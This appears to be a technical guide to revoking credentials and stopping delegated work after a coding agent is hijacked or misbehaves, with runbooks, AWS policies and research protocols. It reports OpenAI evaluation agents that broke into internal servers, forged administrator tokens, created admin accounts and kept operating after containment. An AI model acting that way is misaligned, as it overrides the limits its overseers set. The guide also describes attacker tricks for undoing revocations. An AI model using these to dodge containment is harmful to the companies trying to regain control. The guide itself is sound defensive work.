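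A pipeline's role shouldn't be able to grant more access than it already has. On AWS, that means denying it actions such as `iam:CreateRole`, `iam:AttachRolePolicy`, `iam:CreateAccessKey` and `iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy`. An attacker could use the last of these to change an existing role's trust policy so that the role accepts tokens from their own repository. The company should also check for indirect routes. A job that can start a deployment service with broader permissions may be able to use that service to create a role.

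Some pipelines have to create roles, for example when they set up a new application. In AWS, a permissions boundary caps what a role can do, whatever other permissions it has. An administrator can allow the pipeline to create only roles that have this boundary attached. This takes some effort to set up, and the administrator must also forbid the pipeline from removing or editing the boundary.

### Forged tokens and a stolen signing key

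Expiry does not protect against someone who has the issuer's signing key, because that person can forge a token and set the expiry time that the service checks.

Tying tokens to a client's key doesn't stop a thief who can forge tokens. The thief can create a key pair, put its fingerprint into the forged token, and sign the required statements correctly.

On July 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw to run code on the company's own Artifactory server. They read the server's signing key and forged an administrator token. Half an hour later, they were using the token to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

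Six days later, another run found an encrypted copy of this key left in the server's cache, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The server accepted the new forged token, so it still trusted the stolen key. That isn't surprising, since OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on July 19.

OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to keep a program running on the server, because they could generate new administrator credentials. Removing an attacker's foothold on a server ends most token theft, but it isn't enough here, and neither is rebuilding the server if it still trusts the same key. The forged tokens stop working only when every service that accepts them stops trusting the stolen key.

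Even then, responders have to look for anything the agents created with administrator access, because an account with its own password doesn't depend on the signing key. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created on the server.

An intruder can sometimes get forged permissions signed without stealing the signing key. In June, agents found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens that let them exchange an ordinary credential for a properly signed administrator token. Replacing the signing key would cancel those tokens, but the server would sign new ones until someone fixed the flaw.

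There are two useful ways to reduce the damage from this kind of theft:

- **Keep the key in secure hardware.** The server can ask the hardware to sign a token but can't read the key. An intruder on the server may still be able to get tokens signed, but can't take the key away and use it after the eviction. The agents that came six days later would have found no key to reuse. The server's software has to support this, and signing is usually slower.
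- **Check tokens against the issuer's records.** Instead of relying on the signature alone, a service can ask the issuer whether it has a record of issuing the token. A forged token would normally have no record, unless the intruder can also write to the issuer's database. This adds a request to each check, and services stop accepting tokens if the issuer is unavailable.

GitHub and AWS sign the tokens for the example company's pipeline, but the company may run other software that signs tokens, such as a package server or a Kubernetes cluster. It needs instructions for replacing each of those signing keys, and someone needs to test them before an incident.

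## Revoking an agent's sessions and long-lived tokens

After an incident, a team usually can't wait for credentials to expire. It has to disable every credential in its inventory, in an order that prevents the agent, or whoever controls it, from getting a new one while the team is disabling an old one.

### The order of work

1. Preserve evidence. Save the agent's transcript, the job's logs and any files that the next steps would destroy.
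2. Stop the run, so that nothing inside it can react to the rest of the response.
3. Block minting by closing every route to new credentials.
4. End live sessions. A session is the period during which one set of temporary credentials works.
5. Disable the remaining long-lived credentials.
6. Verify each step with a call that worked before and must now fail.

A long-lived credential that can issue others belongs in step 3. The example company's cloud access key is one, because its holder can request temporary credentials from AWS. The package-publishing token can't issue other credentials, so one person can disable it immediately while a colleague works through the list.

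Responders should save evidence first because most of the later steps destroy some of it. AWS's *Unauthorized tactic spotlight*, which draws on the work of the company's incident response team, advises customers to consider isolating and examining whatever an intruder created or changed before deleting it. This is difficult on GitHub's standard build machines because GitHub discards them when each job ends. The example company's agent should therefore send its transcript off the machine while it runs.

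Saving a transcript takes a minute or two, but copying a disk can take an hour, which is too long to leave a hijacked agent running. A company that runs its own build machines can disconnect the agent's machine from the network and copy the disk afterward.

OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face intrusion shows what can happen when responders skip step 2. On June 26, 2026, agents obtained administrator rights on OpenAI's internal package server and created a user account there. The next day, responders traced a scan of the internal network to agents in a security evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI reports that agents used their access to the package server until July 4, when their activity overloaded it and caused an outage. Responders found the account the next day.

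A GitHub job can keep running after someone cancels it. Steps marked to run "always" still run, and GitHub waits up to five minutes before it terminates the job by force. GitHub's API has a separate force-cancel request that skips those steps. The team should also disable the workflow, or the next issue a stranger opens could start the agent again.

### Revoking sessions before minting is blocked

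The AWS console has a button that revokes a role's active sessions. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button attaches a policy to the role that denies every action to sessions issued before the click or within about 30 seconds after it, to allow time for the policy to propagate. Anyone who assumes the role after that is unaffected.

Suppose the example team presses the button while the agent's job is still running and can still exchange identity tokens for a role with a one-hour maximum:

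| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The team revokes active sessions. The policy covers sessions issued until about 10:00:30. |
| 10:00:40 | The agent's job gets a new identity token from GitHub and exchanges it for a new session. |
| 10:05:00 | The team closes the trust policy, so nobody can start another session. |
| 10:06:00 | The team tests a session from 09:50. AWS denies the call, and the team thinks it has finished. |
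| 11:00:40 | The session from 10:00:40 expires. |

The agent keeps its access for almost 55 minutes after the team's test. If the role allowed twelve-hour sessions, the agent could keep its access until 22:00:40.

The deny policy covers every session if its cutoff time is later than the time AWS issued the last one. A session issued after the cutoff can keep working for as long as the role's maximum session lifetime. The team therefore has to block new sessions first, confirm that AWS refuses to exchange a token for one, and only then choose the cutoff.

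If the team waits to revoke sessions until it has closed the trust policy, existing sessions keep working in the meantime. A team that sees damage happening can revoke sessions immediately, close the trust policy, and revoke again. The second revocation moves the cutoff forward, so it would cover the session from 10:00:40.

AWS effectively recommends this double revocation when an intruder controls a company's outside identity provider. Responders first secure the account that manages the organization, because an intruder there could undo everything else. They then deny all sessions issued before the current time, remove the intruder's route through the identity provider, and afterward revoke each role's sessions.

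### How AWS ends a session

AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that temporary credentials, once issued, "cannot be revoked" before they expire. This seems to contradict the existence of a revoke button, but the button leaves the credentials valid and takes away what they can do. AWS checks permissions on every request, so a deny policy takes effect in the middle of a session. This is the policy that the team in the example needs at 10:05:

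```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {
        "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-10-07T10:05:30Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

`aws:TokenIssueTime` is when AWS created the temporary credentials. Requests signed with a long-lived access key don't have this value, so the policy doesn't affect them.

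AWS checks a role's trust policy when a job asks to assume the role, but not again during the session. Editing the policy therefore blocks new sessions without ending live ones. Any change at GitHub, such as deleting the workflow, has the same effect. AWS gives the example of an employee who starts a twelve-hour session at 8 a.m. If an administrator removes his account at the identity provider at 9 a.m., he can still use AWS until 8 p.m.

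Responders can choose how much of a role to shut down:

- They can deny everything to the role. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this the fastest option, but it also blocks every legitimate program that uses the role.
- They can deny only older sessions. Legitimate jobs then have to get new credentials, and some will fail at first because AWS's command-line tool keeps credentials until they expire. Deleting its cache fixes this.
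- They can deny one session by name. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* shows how to do this with the `aws:userid` condition, which combines the role's ID with the session name.

The third option isn't safe for the example company, because a hijacked agent could have started a second session under a name it chose. AWS also has a source identity field, which nobody can change after the session starts, but GitHub's standard tokens don't set it. The company should therefore deny all the role's older sessions. This causes little disruption because its other jobs use different roles.

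A session in one role can also be used to start a session in a second, if the second role's trust policy allows it. Revoking the first role's sessions doesn't affect the second's, so the team also has to revoke the sessions of every role that the agent's role could assume. The inventory should already list these roles.

Explicitly denying a role's permissions is stronger than removing them. A storage bucket's own policy can grant access to a role by name, and this grant can keep working after someone empties the role's policy. AWS notes that an explicit denial in the role's policy overrides the bucket's grant.

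The usual order doesn't apply to employees who sign in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for staff. An administrator should stop the user's session before disabling the user, because AWS's *Revoke user access* warns that the console can't stop the session afterward. An administrator who disables the user first has to re-enable them, stop the session and disable them again. Either way, a deny policy has to stay in place for at least 12 hours, by which time any role sessions the user already had will have expired.

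### Sessions that outlive an AWS key

Kruse explains in *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key* that rotating a user's key does not disable the temporary credentials obtained with it, but deleting the user does. These credentials can last up to 36 hours.

CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* describes intruders who used a stolen key to call `GetFederationToken`, an AWS request that returns temporary credentials for a user. Their sessions kept working after the victims deactivated the key. Frichette's *Survive Access Key Deletion with sts:GetFederationToken* adds that these credentials can't change users or roles through the AWS API, but they can if the intruder uses them to open the web console.

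CrowdStrike and Frichette both recommend attaching a deny-all policy to the user, which also covers the user's temporary credentials. Kruse suggests leaving it in place for 36 hours. In the example, the team should attach the policy to `build-agent` and deactivate the key.

If the thief used the key to take on a role, the resulting session belongs to the role. Denying the user all permissions or deleting the user doesn't end that session, so the team has to revoke the role's sessions too. Kruse's post, written over a decade ago, treats role sessions as a minor concern because they lasted an hour at most at the time. They can now last up to 12 hours if the role allows it.

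When AWS finds a key in public, it sometimes attaches a quarantine policy before the customer acts. TNW's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* cites one practitioner who reads that policy as still allowing the key to take on other roles, run commands on machines and turn off activity logging. According to the article, nobody has demonstrated such an attack, but the team shouldn't treat a quarantined key as disabled.

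### Intruders who undo a revocation

AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* explains that changes to users, roles and policies spread gradually across AWS's systems and tells customers to check that a change has taken effect. In 2025, the researcher Eduard Agavriloae measured a delay of about four seconds, during which a deleted access key could still be used to create a new one.

Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* reports that AWS has since fixed that case but not the wider problem. A new deny policy appears in the user's list of policies before AWS enforces it, so an intruder who watches the list and has permission to change it can remove the policy before it takes effect. Kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* describes an individual's tests from February 2026, which reproduced this on an administrator account. A script removed the deny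 policy three seconds after it appeared, and the credentials still worked ten seconds after the attempted revocation.

The attack requires permission to edit policies. A pipeline role without that permission can still make other calls during the four seconds, but it can't cancel the revocation, which is another reason to deny it the permission in advance.

For an identity with administrator rights, Agavriloae recommends starting with a service control policy, a rule that a company sets above its individual AWS accounts. An intruder inside one of those accounts can't remove it. These policies also take time to spread, sometimes minutes, although he describes the effect as immediate, so the team still has to test them. They don't apply to the account that manages the organization, so an intruder there needs a separate response.

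Teams should plan for more than four seconds in any case, since AWS says that a policy change might take a few minutes.

### Google Cloud and Microsoft Entra

In Google Cloud's federation settings, an administrator can disable a provider, which is the record of one outside issuer, or the pool that contains it. Disabling the provider stops new token exchanges, but tokens that Google has already issued continue to work. Disabling the pool blocks those tokens too, although they work again if somebody re-enables the pool before they expire.

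Some jobs act through a service account instead. As with an AWS key, deleting the account's key doesn't stop tokens already obtained with it, which normally keep working for up to an hour. To stop them, the team has to disable the account.

In Kabinet's tests, disabling a service account took about five seconds to take full effect. In that time the account, which had owner rights, re-enabled itself. Google's guidance allows longer, about two minutes for most permission changes and sometimes seven minutes or more.

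In Entra, an access token usually lasts between 60 and 90 minutes. A service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires, even if an administrator has disabled the account. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation notifies participating services of events such as an account being disabled, so that they can refuse the token early.

Kabinet disabled a user with administrator rights, and in one test the old token stopped working after about 9 seconds. In another, the change took 14 seconds to appear. Kabinet also cites Microsoft's warning that the process can take up to 15 minutes. In the second test, a script re-enabled the account as soon as it detected the change. The old token still stopped working and new sign-ins failed at first, but the account worked again after a wait. Someone with administrator rights and the password could therefore regain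 access after an apparently successful revocation.

Both tests used an ordinary user account. Microsoft supports continuous access evaluation in fewer situations for software identities, so a team should assume that an agent's token will stay valid until it expires unless a test shows otherwise.

### GitHub and Kubernetes

GitHub has three kinds of token that a coding agent is likely to hold:

- The job token stops working when the job ends, so the way to revoke it is to cancel the job.
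- An installation token belongs to a GitHub App, a software identity that an organization can install on its repositories. The token lasts one hour, but the app has a private key with which it can request more. Suspending the installation blocks both old and new tokens. If the private key leaked, the team should also delete it, because it works for every organization that installed the app.
- A personal access token works until its expiry date or until someone deletes it. The owner's other tokens and SSH keys remain valid. If the owner can't be found, anyone who has a copy of the token can submit it to GitHub for revocation.

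The example company's repository token is a developer's personal token. Anyone who holds it may be able to push a workflow that requests an identity token for another role, so deleting the repository token belongs in step 3.

Kubernetes gives each pod a token bound to that pod, and the cluster rejects the token within about a minute of the pod's deletion. But a pod often belongs to a larger unit that replaces missing copies. If the malicious program starts with the pod, the replacement will run it with a new token, so the team has to shut down the larger unit before deleting the pod.

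Other credentials in a cluster can outlive the pod:

- An outside service that checks only the token's signature doesn't know about the deletion and will accept the token until it expires. AWS is one such service if the company has registered the cluster as an issuer.
- Older clusters may have tokens stored in secret objects with no expiry date. Deleting the secret object, or the service account behind it, disables the token.
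- Some administrators sign in with certificates, which Kubernetes can't revoke individually. The team can remove the permissions of the name in the certificate, but the certificate stays valid until it expires or the cluster stops trusting whoever signed it.
- A thief with a node's credentials can request tokens for other pods on that node, as the agents did at Hugging Face. The team has to take the node out of service before deleting the pods.

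### OAuth connections

RFC 7009 is the standard for revoking an OAuth connection's refresh token and the access tokens obtained with it. The agent's software sends the token to the issuing service's revocation address, and the service cancels the token.

The standard requires services that implement it to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends support for revoking access tokens. When someone revokes a refresh token, a service that can revoke access tokens should also cancel those issued under the same authorization. On other services, those access tokens keep working until they expire, often for about an hour. Revoking only an access token may accomplish little, because whoever holds the refresh token can use it to get another.

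Under RFC 7009, a service reports success even if it doesn't recognize the token, so a success response doesn't prove that the team revoked the right one. The team should check by trying to exchange the refresh token for a new access token.

### Model API keys and how long to keep testing

A model API key may keep working for a time after a team disables it in the provider's console. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon measured this delay for Google's API keys, which can give access to Gemini models. PPC Land (2026) dates the study to May 21, 2026. In each of ten trials, Leon deleted a key and sent three to five requests per second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came between 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16 minutes.

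The delay depends on the type of key. Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working after about one minute, and service account keys after about five seconds. Leon works for Aikido, which sells security testing, but anyone with a Google account could repeat the experiment. Google closed his report without planning a fix, and he understood that Google considers the delay a known property of the system.

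During the delay, some of Google's servers accept the key and others refuse it. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. A single refusal is therefore poor evidence that the key has stopped working. If each request has a 5% chance of success, a team that makes one test call has a 95% chance of wrongly concluding that the key no longer works. The team would need 59 refusals in a row to bring that chance below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048.

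Even that assumes each request reaches a random server. Leon found that results differed consistently by region. A median of 22% of requests succeeded from Google's Asian region, compared with about 49% from its US and European regions. A responder in Singapore might therefore see mostly refusals while a thief elsewhere still had access.

He advises allowing 30 minutes after deletion and watching the key's usage during that time. Google's usage graph groups requests made with any deleted key under one label, so it doesn't show which deleted key a rejected request used. Administrators can also restore a deleted key, so the team should check that nobody has.

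Leon didn't test other model providers. A team that uses one can measure in advance how long a deleted key keeps working by creating a spare key, deleting it, and calling the model with it until the calls fail.

### Revocation by credential

The times in this table come from small tests unless the row gives another basis, and they shouldn't replace a test during the incident.

| Credential | Action | Time to effect | What survives |
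|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role session | Deny sessions issued before a set time | About 4 seconds in tests; AWS allows a few minutes | Later sessions and sessions in other roles |
| AWS access key | Deactivate it and deny the user everything | About 4 seconds in tests; AWS allows a few minutes | Role sessions that someone started with the key |
| Google service account | Disable the account | About 5 seconds | Separate API keys in the same project |
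| Google API key | Delete it | 8 to 23 minutes | An option to restore the key |
| Newer Gemini key | Delete it | About 1 minute | The project's other keys |
| Entra user | Disable the account | 9 to 14 seconds; Microsoft allows 15 minutes | Tokens at services without continuous access evaluation |
| GitHub job token | Cancel the job | Up to 5 minutes, by GitHub's limit | Secrets that someone read with it |
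| GitHub App installation token | Suspend the installation | Not measured | The app's access to other organizations |
| GitHub personal token | Delete it | Not measured | The owner's other tokens and SSH keys |
| Kubernetes pod token | Delete the pod and stop its replacement | About 1 minute, by design | Access to outside services until the token expires |
| OAuth refresh token | Revoke it at the issuing service | Depends on the service | Access tokens, at some services |
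| Other model API keys | Delete the key in the provider's console | Not measured | The account's other keys |

### OpenAI's containment on July 20

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident included most of the six steps, though on a much larger scale. After an alert on July 19, responders stopped the active runs of the evaluation and began disabling it everywhere. They also began revoking credentials that day, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which follows a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

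In the first hours of July 20, they terminated six pods that models had created, disabled 311 repositories on the package server and removed 22 administrator accounts. An agent in a new run could have picked up credentials that earlier agents had posted in the repositories.

Because agents could still forge administrator tokens, OpenAI also fixed the routes by which agents had gained administrator rights, blocked its research workloads from reaching the package server, and later removed the server from that environment. Forged tokens are useless if their holder can't reach any service that accepts them. OpenAI doesn't give times for the individual actions, so it's unclear whether responders blocked minting before or after removing the accounts.

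Stopping the runs took longer than the first night. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the model family were shut down by July 23, but on July 29 it found and stopped another one that had been receiving little traffic. A company with one coding agent won't have this problem on the same scale, but it should still search for other copies of the agent before reporting that it is off.

That same day, Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of the credentials in the agents' preserved files, which led OpenAI to suspect that the two companies were investigating the same incident. If the responders had deleted the files first, they might have taken longer to make the connection.

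The episode also shows that a responder shouldn't test credentials that belong to someone else, because the owner would see another unauthorized login. Only the owner can revoke them and confirm that they no longer work.

### Salesloft Drift

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that companies use to identify promising sales contacts. Customers gave Drift OAuth tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, where they keep records of clients and support cases. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from the accounts of more than 700 companies.

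Google's threat researchers, quoted by Okta, say the theft began as early as August 8 and continued until at least August 18. Drift revoked its credentials on August 20, and Cloudflare, a Drift customer, didn't receive notice until August 23. The stolen tokens therefore worked for up to 12 days, and Cloudflare learned of the theft up to 15 days after it began.

The revocation on August 20 cut off access to Salesforce but did not revoke the credentials in the copied data, which included 104 of Cloudflare's own API tokens. Cloudflare had to revoke those itself and couldn't start until it knew about the breach. A company that revokes its customers' tokens should tell them at the same time, because they may have other credentials to replace.

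Okta argues that the main problem was a missing protocol. It says companies need a shared system of signals so that a revocation in one place takes effect everywhere within seconds, and it sells products for this purpose. Such signals could have saved Cloudflare up to three days. Faster detection would have helped more, because the other 12 days passed before Drift revoked anything, when there was no revocation to share.

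Each customer could also have removed Drift's access from its own Salesforce account, without a new protocol, if it had known there was a reason to. A company should therefore write down how to disconnect every outside service that holds a token to its data, so that when it learns of a breach it doesn't have to wait for the vendor to act.

### A runbook for the example company

Suppose the company has moved its agent to a role called `agent-run` but hasn't yet disabled the old `build-agent` key or removed the other secrets from the pipeline. Two people respond. One revokes the publishing token at the package registry immediately, and the other works through these steps:

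1. Save the agent's transcript, the run number and copies of the current permissions and trust policies. The team needs the policies to work out what the agent could reach, and the next steps change some of them.
2. Disable the agent's workflow, cancel the run, and check for other runs of the same agent. If the run hasn't ended after a minute, use the force-cancel request.
3. Close the trust policy of `agent-run` by changing `Allow` to `Deny`. Deny `build-agent` everything and deactivate its key. Delete the repository token.
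4. Once AWS refuses an exchange, revoke the older sessions of `agent-run` and of every role that the agent, the old key or the repository token could have reached.
5. Delete the model API key and the email service's key. Change the test database's password and then close its open connections. Remove the staging server's SSH key and then end any open logins.
6. Test everything, and keep testing until the longest delay in the table for these credentials has passed.

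These commands cover most of steps 2 to 4:

```
gh workflow disable agent.yml
gh run cancel RUN_ID
aws iam update-assume-role-policy --role-name agent-run --policy-document file://closed-trust.json
aws iam put-user-policy --user-name build-agent --policy-name deny-all --policy-document file://deny-all.json
aws iam update-access-key --user-name build-agent --access-key-id OLD_KEY_ID --status Inactive
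aws iam put-role-policy --role-name agent-run --policy-name deny-older --policy-document file://deny-older.json
```

Whoever runs the AWS commands needs an account that can edit these policies and that the agent couldn't have reached. The company should create that account before an incident and exempt it from any emergency rule that would lock out everyone else.

The database and the staging server each need two actions because changing a password or removing a key affects only new logins, so a thief who is already connected can stay connected. As on AWS, the order matters because if the team closes the connections first, the thief can log in again with the old password.

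The test in step 6 needs a credential issued before the revocation. Kruse recommends requesting temporary credentials, applying the policy, and then confirming that AWS denies a call made with those credentials. The company can prepare a small workflow for this, with no agent and no outside code. The team starts it before step 3. The workflow gets a session in `agent-run`, reads one harmless file every ten seconds, and reports only whether each read worked. The reads should succeed until step 4 and fail soon afterward. A second copy, started after step 3, should fail to get a session.

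A test of the revocation should use a call that the role had permission to make, such as reading from the build bucket. Many engineers check AWS credentials with `aws sts get-caller-identity`, but AWS answers that request even if a policy denies the caller everything, so a team that relied on it would think the revocation had failed.

The AWS and GitHub steps should take about ten minutes if the company has practiced them. The model key may take longer. If it is one of Google's older API keys, the team should leave the incident open for at least 30 minutes after deleting the key. Tasks that GitHub, AWS or another service accepted before the revocation may still be running, and the team has to find and cancel them separately.

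## Stopping delegated access and queued work

Work an agent started can continue after all its credentials stop working. By the time the team revokes the agent's token, the agent may have used it to get another token, start a second agent or schedule a job. It may also have submitted an operation that a service has approved and won't check again.

Suppose the example company's agent did three things before the team stopped it:

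- It asked a review agent to check its changes. The review agent has its own role and passes part of the work to a scanning agent at another company. The example company's release workflow uses the same review agent.
- It added a job to the repository that GitHub starts every night.
- It uploaded a build to the storage bucket. A separate program copies new builds to the company's download site at noon.

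In this graph, each arrow points from whatever gave the authority or started the work to whatever received it:

```
agent's run      -> review agent    -> outside scanning agent
release workflow -> review agent
agent's run      -> nightly job     -> new cloud session every night
agent's run      -> accepted upload -> copy to download site at noon
```

Revoking the sessions of `agent-run` stops only the agent itself. The review agent has a session in a different role, GitHub issues a new identity token to the nightly job each time it runs, and the copying program uses its own permissions. The credential inventory lists what someone could have used, so it doesn't show all of this delegated and queued work. The team has to trace that work from records of what the agent actually started.

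A cancellation request may not stop the work either. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that neither MCP nor A2A (a protocol for communication between agents) guarantees that cancellation will succeed, so a service can acknowledge the request while the work continues. They cite tests of agent frameworks in which tasks continued after being cancelled or ran a second time.

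### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang propose a way to prove that one source of authority, which they call a root, can no longer cause anything new. In the example, the root is the company's permission for the agent's run. Each root has a version number, called an epoch, so that a company can retire one grant and later issue another under the same root.

A carrier is anything that can hold or pass on authority, such as a token, a queued message, a timer or a half-finished operation. A sink is a place where an operation takes effect, such as the storage bucket. The protocol has six steps:

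1. **Make the cut.** A central ledger retires the current epoch. From then on, nobody can issue, delegate or extend authority under it. The same transaction fixes the list of systems to check and the list of messages already in transit.
2. **Find what depends on the retired grant.** This includes every carrier whose current authority comes from that grant, even if some other grant could also have justified it.
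3. **Install fences.** Each sink starts to reject operations authorized under the old epoch. This can't happen everywhere at once, so some operations will get in between the cut and the fence.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Each one must have exactly one recorded outcome: accepted, rejected by a fence or expired.
5. **Collect signed reports.** Each system scans its own records after its fence is in place and reports what it found.
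6. **Combine the reports.** A verifier issues a certificate only if the reports cover every system on the list and agree with each other.

The certificate claims that the root is quiescent. Let c be the cut and bₚ the moment when sink p installs its fence. The claim holds if:

- at every sink p, c came before bₚ
- p has accepted no operation under the retired grant after bₚ
- p has issued a receipt for each operation it accepted under that grant before bₚ, if the operation was unfinished at c or arrived later
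- every dependent carrier has ended, can have no further effect or has moved to other authority
- every message in transit at c has one recorded outcome.

Suppose the company makes the cut at 10:05:00 and the bucket installs its fence at 10:05:20. The bucket accepts an upload that arrives at 10:05:10 and later issues a receipt for it, but rejects one that arrives at 10:05:30. Each sink applies its fence according to the order of events in its own log, so the systems' clocks don't need to match.

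Messages in transit need separate tracking because the sending and receiving systems can both report accurately and still miss one. The sender might report that it has nothing left to send just before sending another message, and the receiver might report an empty queue just before that message arrives. The protocol tracks each message by a unique identifier because a lost message and a duplicated one could cancel out if it compared only totals.

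Work can continue if a second source of authority is sufficient on its own. For example, if either the agent's run or the release workflow can authorize the review agent, the company can move an unfinished review to the release workflow's authority. The move requires a new authorization decision and can't change the operation or add permissions. If the review needed approval from both, it ends when either approval is lost.

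### Proof of closure and uncertain operations

Zhu and Wang list the evidence that different kinds of systems would have to supply. In simplified form:

| What may still be active | Evidence that closes it | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| A task at another agent | Its final status, an account of any tasks it started, and fences where they could take effect | A reply that accepts the cancellation |
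| A token | The issuer's refusal of it and of every token derived from it, with a known limit on the delay | Successful revocation when nobody knows which tokens came from it |
| A queue or schedule | A fence on new entries, a log without gaps, and an outcome for each accepted message | An empty queue, if the schedule that fills it is still active |
| A prepared operation | Its final result, or proof that it had no effect | A timeout |

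The verifier returns one of three verdicts. Quiescent means that the evidence is complete, Not-Quiescent means that the verifier has found something specific that is still open, and Indeterminate means that evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer or retrying more often never turns a Not-Quiescent or Indeterminate verdict into Quiescent.

This strictness is justified because, when an outside service stops answering after it receives a request, the company cannot determine from its own side whether the service dropped the request or will carry it out later. The operation therefore has to stay on the list as unknown. As a result, one permanently unreachable service can prevent a certificate from ever being issued.

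A certificate doesn't undo anything that a sink accepted before its fence, and later delivery counts as part of the accepted operation. In the example, the bucket could issue a receipt for the agent's build, the verifier could declare the root quiescent, and the build could still appear on the download site at noon. To prevent that, the company would have to make the download site a sink, with its own check before each copy.

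### Tests of the protocol

Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases, all run locally without contacting any real service. The most informative cases compare ways of stopping the same kind of operation. In each of these cases, a worker program had already scheduled the operation when the controller intervened, and the worker acknowledged the cancellation before it tried to carry out the operation.

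| What the controller did | Cases | Late operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Made the cut, with no fence at the sink | 1 | Accepted |
| Made the cut and installed the fence | 2 | Rejected in both |

The fence also held in one case where the ledger restarted and in another where a program had loaded its data before the cut. The results in all 17 cases matched what the researchers had specified in advance. A separately written checker reached the same result in all 17 and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation.

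These are good results for software tests, but they don't show that the protocol works with existing cloud services. The researchers chose the test cases themselves, and the operations wrote harmless entries to a local file. The researchers also prove that a certificate can't be wrong if nine assumptions hold. One assumption is that the list of systems is complete, which is hard to guarantee for an agent that can find new tools during a run. Another is that every sink can install a fence, so a company would need each provider it uses to cooperate.

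### VERA and agents with several sources of authority

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of which agents should lose their authority when someone withdraws one delegation. VERA stands for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, where an edge is one arrow in a graph like the example company's.

Let G be the graph and reach(G) the set of agents that someone can get to from a trusted starting point by following the arrows. If the company withdraws edge e, the agents that should lose authority are:

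T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without," so T contains the agents that were reachable before the withdrawal but not after it. Suppose the company withdraws the edge from the agent's run to the review agent. The release workflow still leads to the review agent and from there to the scanning agent, so T is empty and both agents keep their authority.

Two simpler methods give wrong answers. The first revokes the agent at the end of the arrow and everything below it, which would shut down both agents and break the release workflow. The second revokes only agents inside the company's own systems. If the release workflow didn't exist, this method would stop the review agent but miss the scanning agent at the other company.

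When a company withdraws several arrows at once, the program should calculate T for all of them together. If the company withdraws both arrows into the review agent, that agent should lose its authority. But if the program calculates T separately for each arrow, it gets an empty set both times and revokes nobody. In 39,991 sets of withdrawals on randomly generated graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. Liu and colleagues don't claim that this rate holds in practice. The error matters after an incident, though, when a team is likely to withdraw many delegations at once.

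VERA lets each company check the result of a revocation without asking a central service. The delegating company signs the edge, and the receiving agent's company signs a complete list of the edges it has accepted. Whoever revokes an edge distributes a proof that lists the agents losing authority and gives a surviving path for every other agent. A signed roster of all the agents prevents anyone from leaving one out.

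The method depends on several assumptions:

- One surviving path is enough to authorize an agent. If an agent needs approval from two parents, the formula gives the wrong answer.
- The companies already know each other's public keys, and none of them signs contradictory records.
- The checker has received the revocation. VERA doesn't deliver it, so the answer is correct only for the revocations that the checker has seen.

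In their main test, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and repeated each one 20 times. The checker accepted all 500 proofs. VERA preserved the shared agent in all 320 withdrawals where it had another source of authority, whereas revoking everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation always shut it down. Because the repetitions were deterministic, the 320 withdrawals probably represent only 16 different situations.

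Over a larger set of 1,960 withdrawals, revoking everything below the arrow was correct in 35.7% of cases, and revoking only within one company was correct in 49%. These percentages depend on the workflows the researchers built. Their survey of 28 outside LangGraph applications offers some evidence that shared components are common, since 31 of the 47 extracted graphs had at least one component with several parents. Checking a proof for 2,000 agents took less than half a second, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

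### What each method can guarantee

| | VERA | Root-scoped quiescence |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Who loses authority? | Can the old authority still cause anything new? |
| Review agent | Stays authorized through the release workflow | Can finish the agent's task only after a new authorization decision |
| Nightly job | Covered only if someone recorded it as a signed delegation | Must be ended or fenced |
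| Accepted upload | Not covered | Needs a receipt, but isn't undone |
| If information is missing | May give an outdated answer | Gives no certificate |

VERA would leave the review agent authorized but wouldn't determine what should happen to a task the hijacked agent had already given it. Zhu and Wang require a new decision on that task because a legitimate shared agent could otherwise keep acting on the hijacked agent's authority. A company could use VERA's calculation to decide which agents may continue and the quiescence protocol to handle their unfinished work.

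After a hijacking, the example team should suspend the shared review agent, check what it received, and then decide whether to restore it. The hijacked agent may have sent text that hijacked the review agent too, and the review agent's legitimate connection to the release workflow would then make it more dangerous. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking an entire agent is appropriate when someone has compromised its key. VERA is more useful for routine changes, such as the end of a project.

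### Tokens narrowed offline

Some tokens let an agent delegate access without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, discusses two such formats, Macaroons and Biscuits. An agent that holds one can add a restriction, such as "read only" or "this folder only," and give the narrower token to a sub-agent.

A Macaroon does this with a chain of keyed hashes. The issuer calculates the first signature from a secret key and the token's identifier. Whoever adds a restriction calculates a new signature from the old one:

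s₀ = HMAC(key, identifier)

sᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(sᵢ, restriction)

HMAC is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The sub-agent receives only the last signature, so it can add restrictions but can't remove any.

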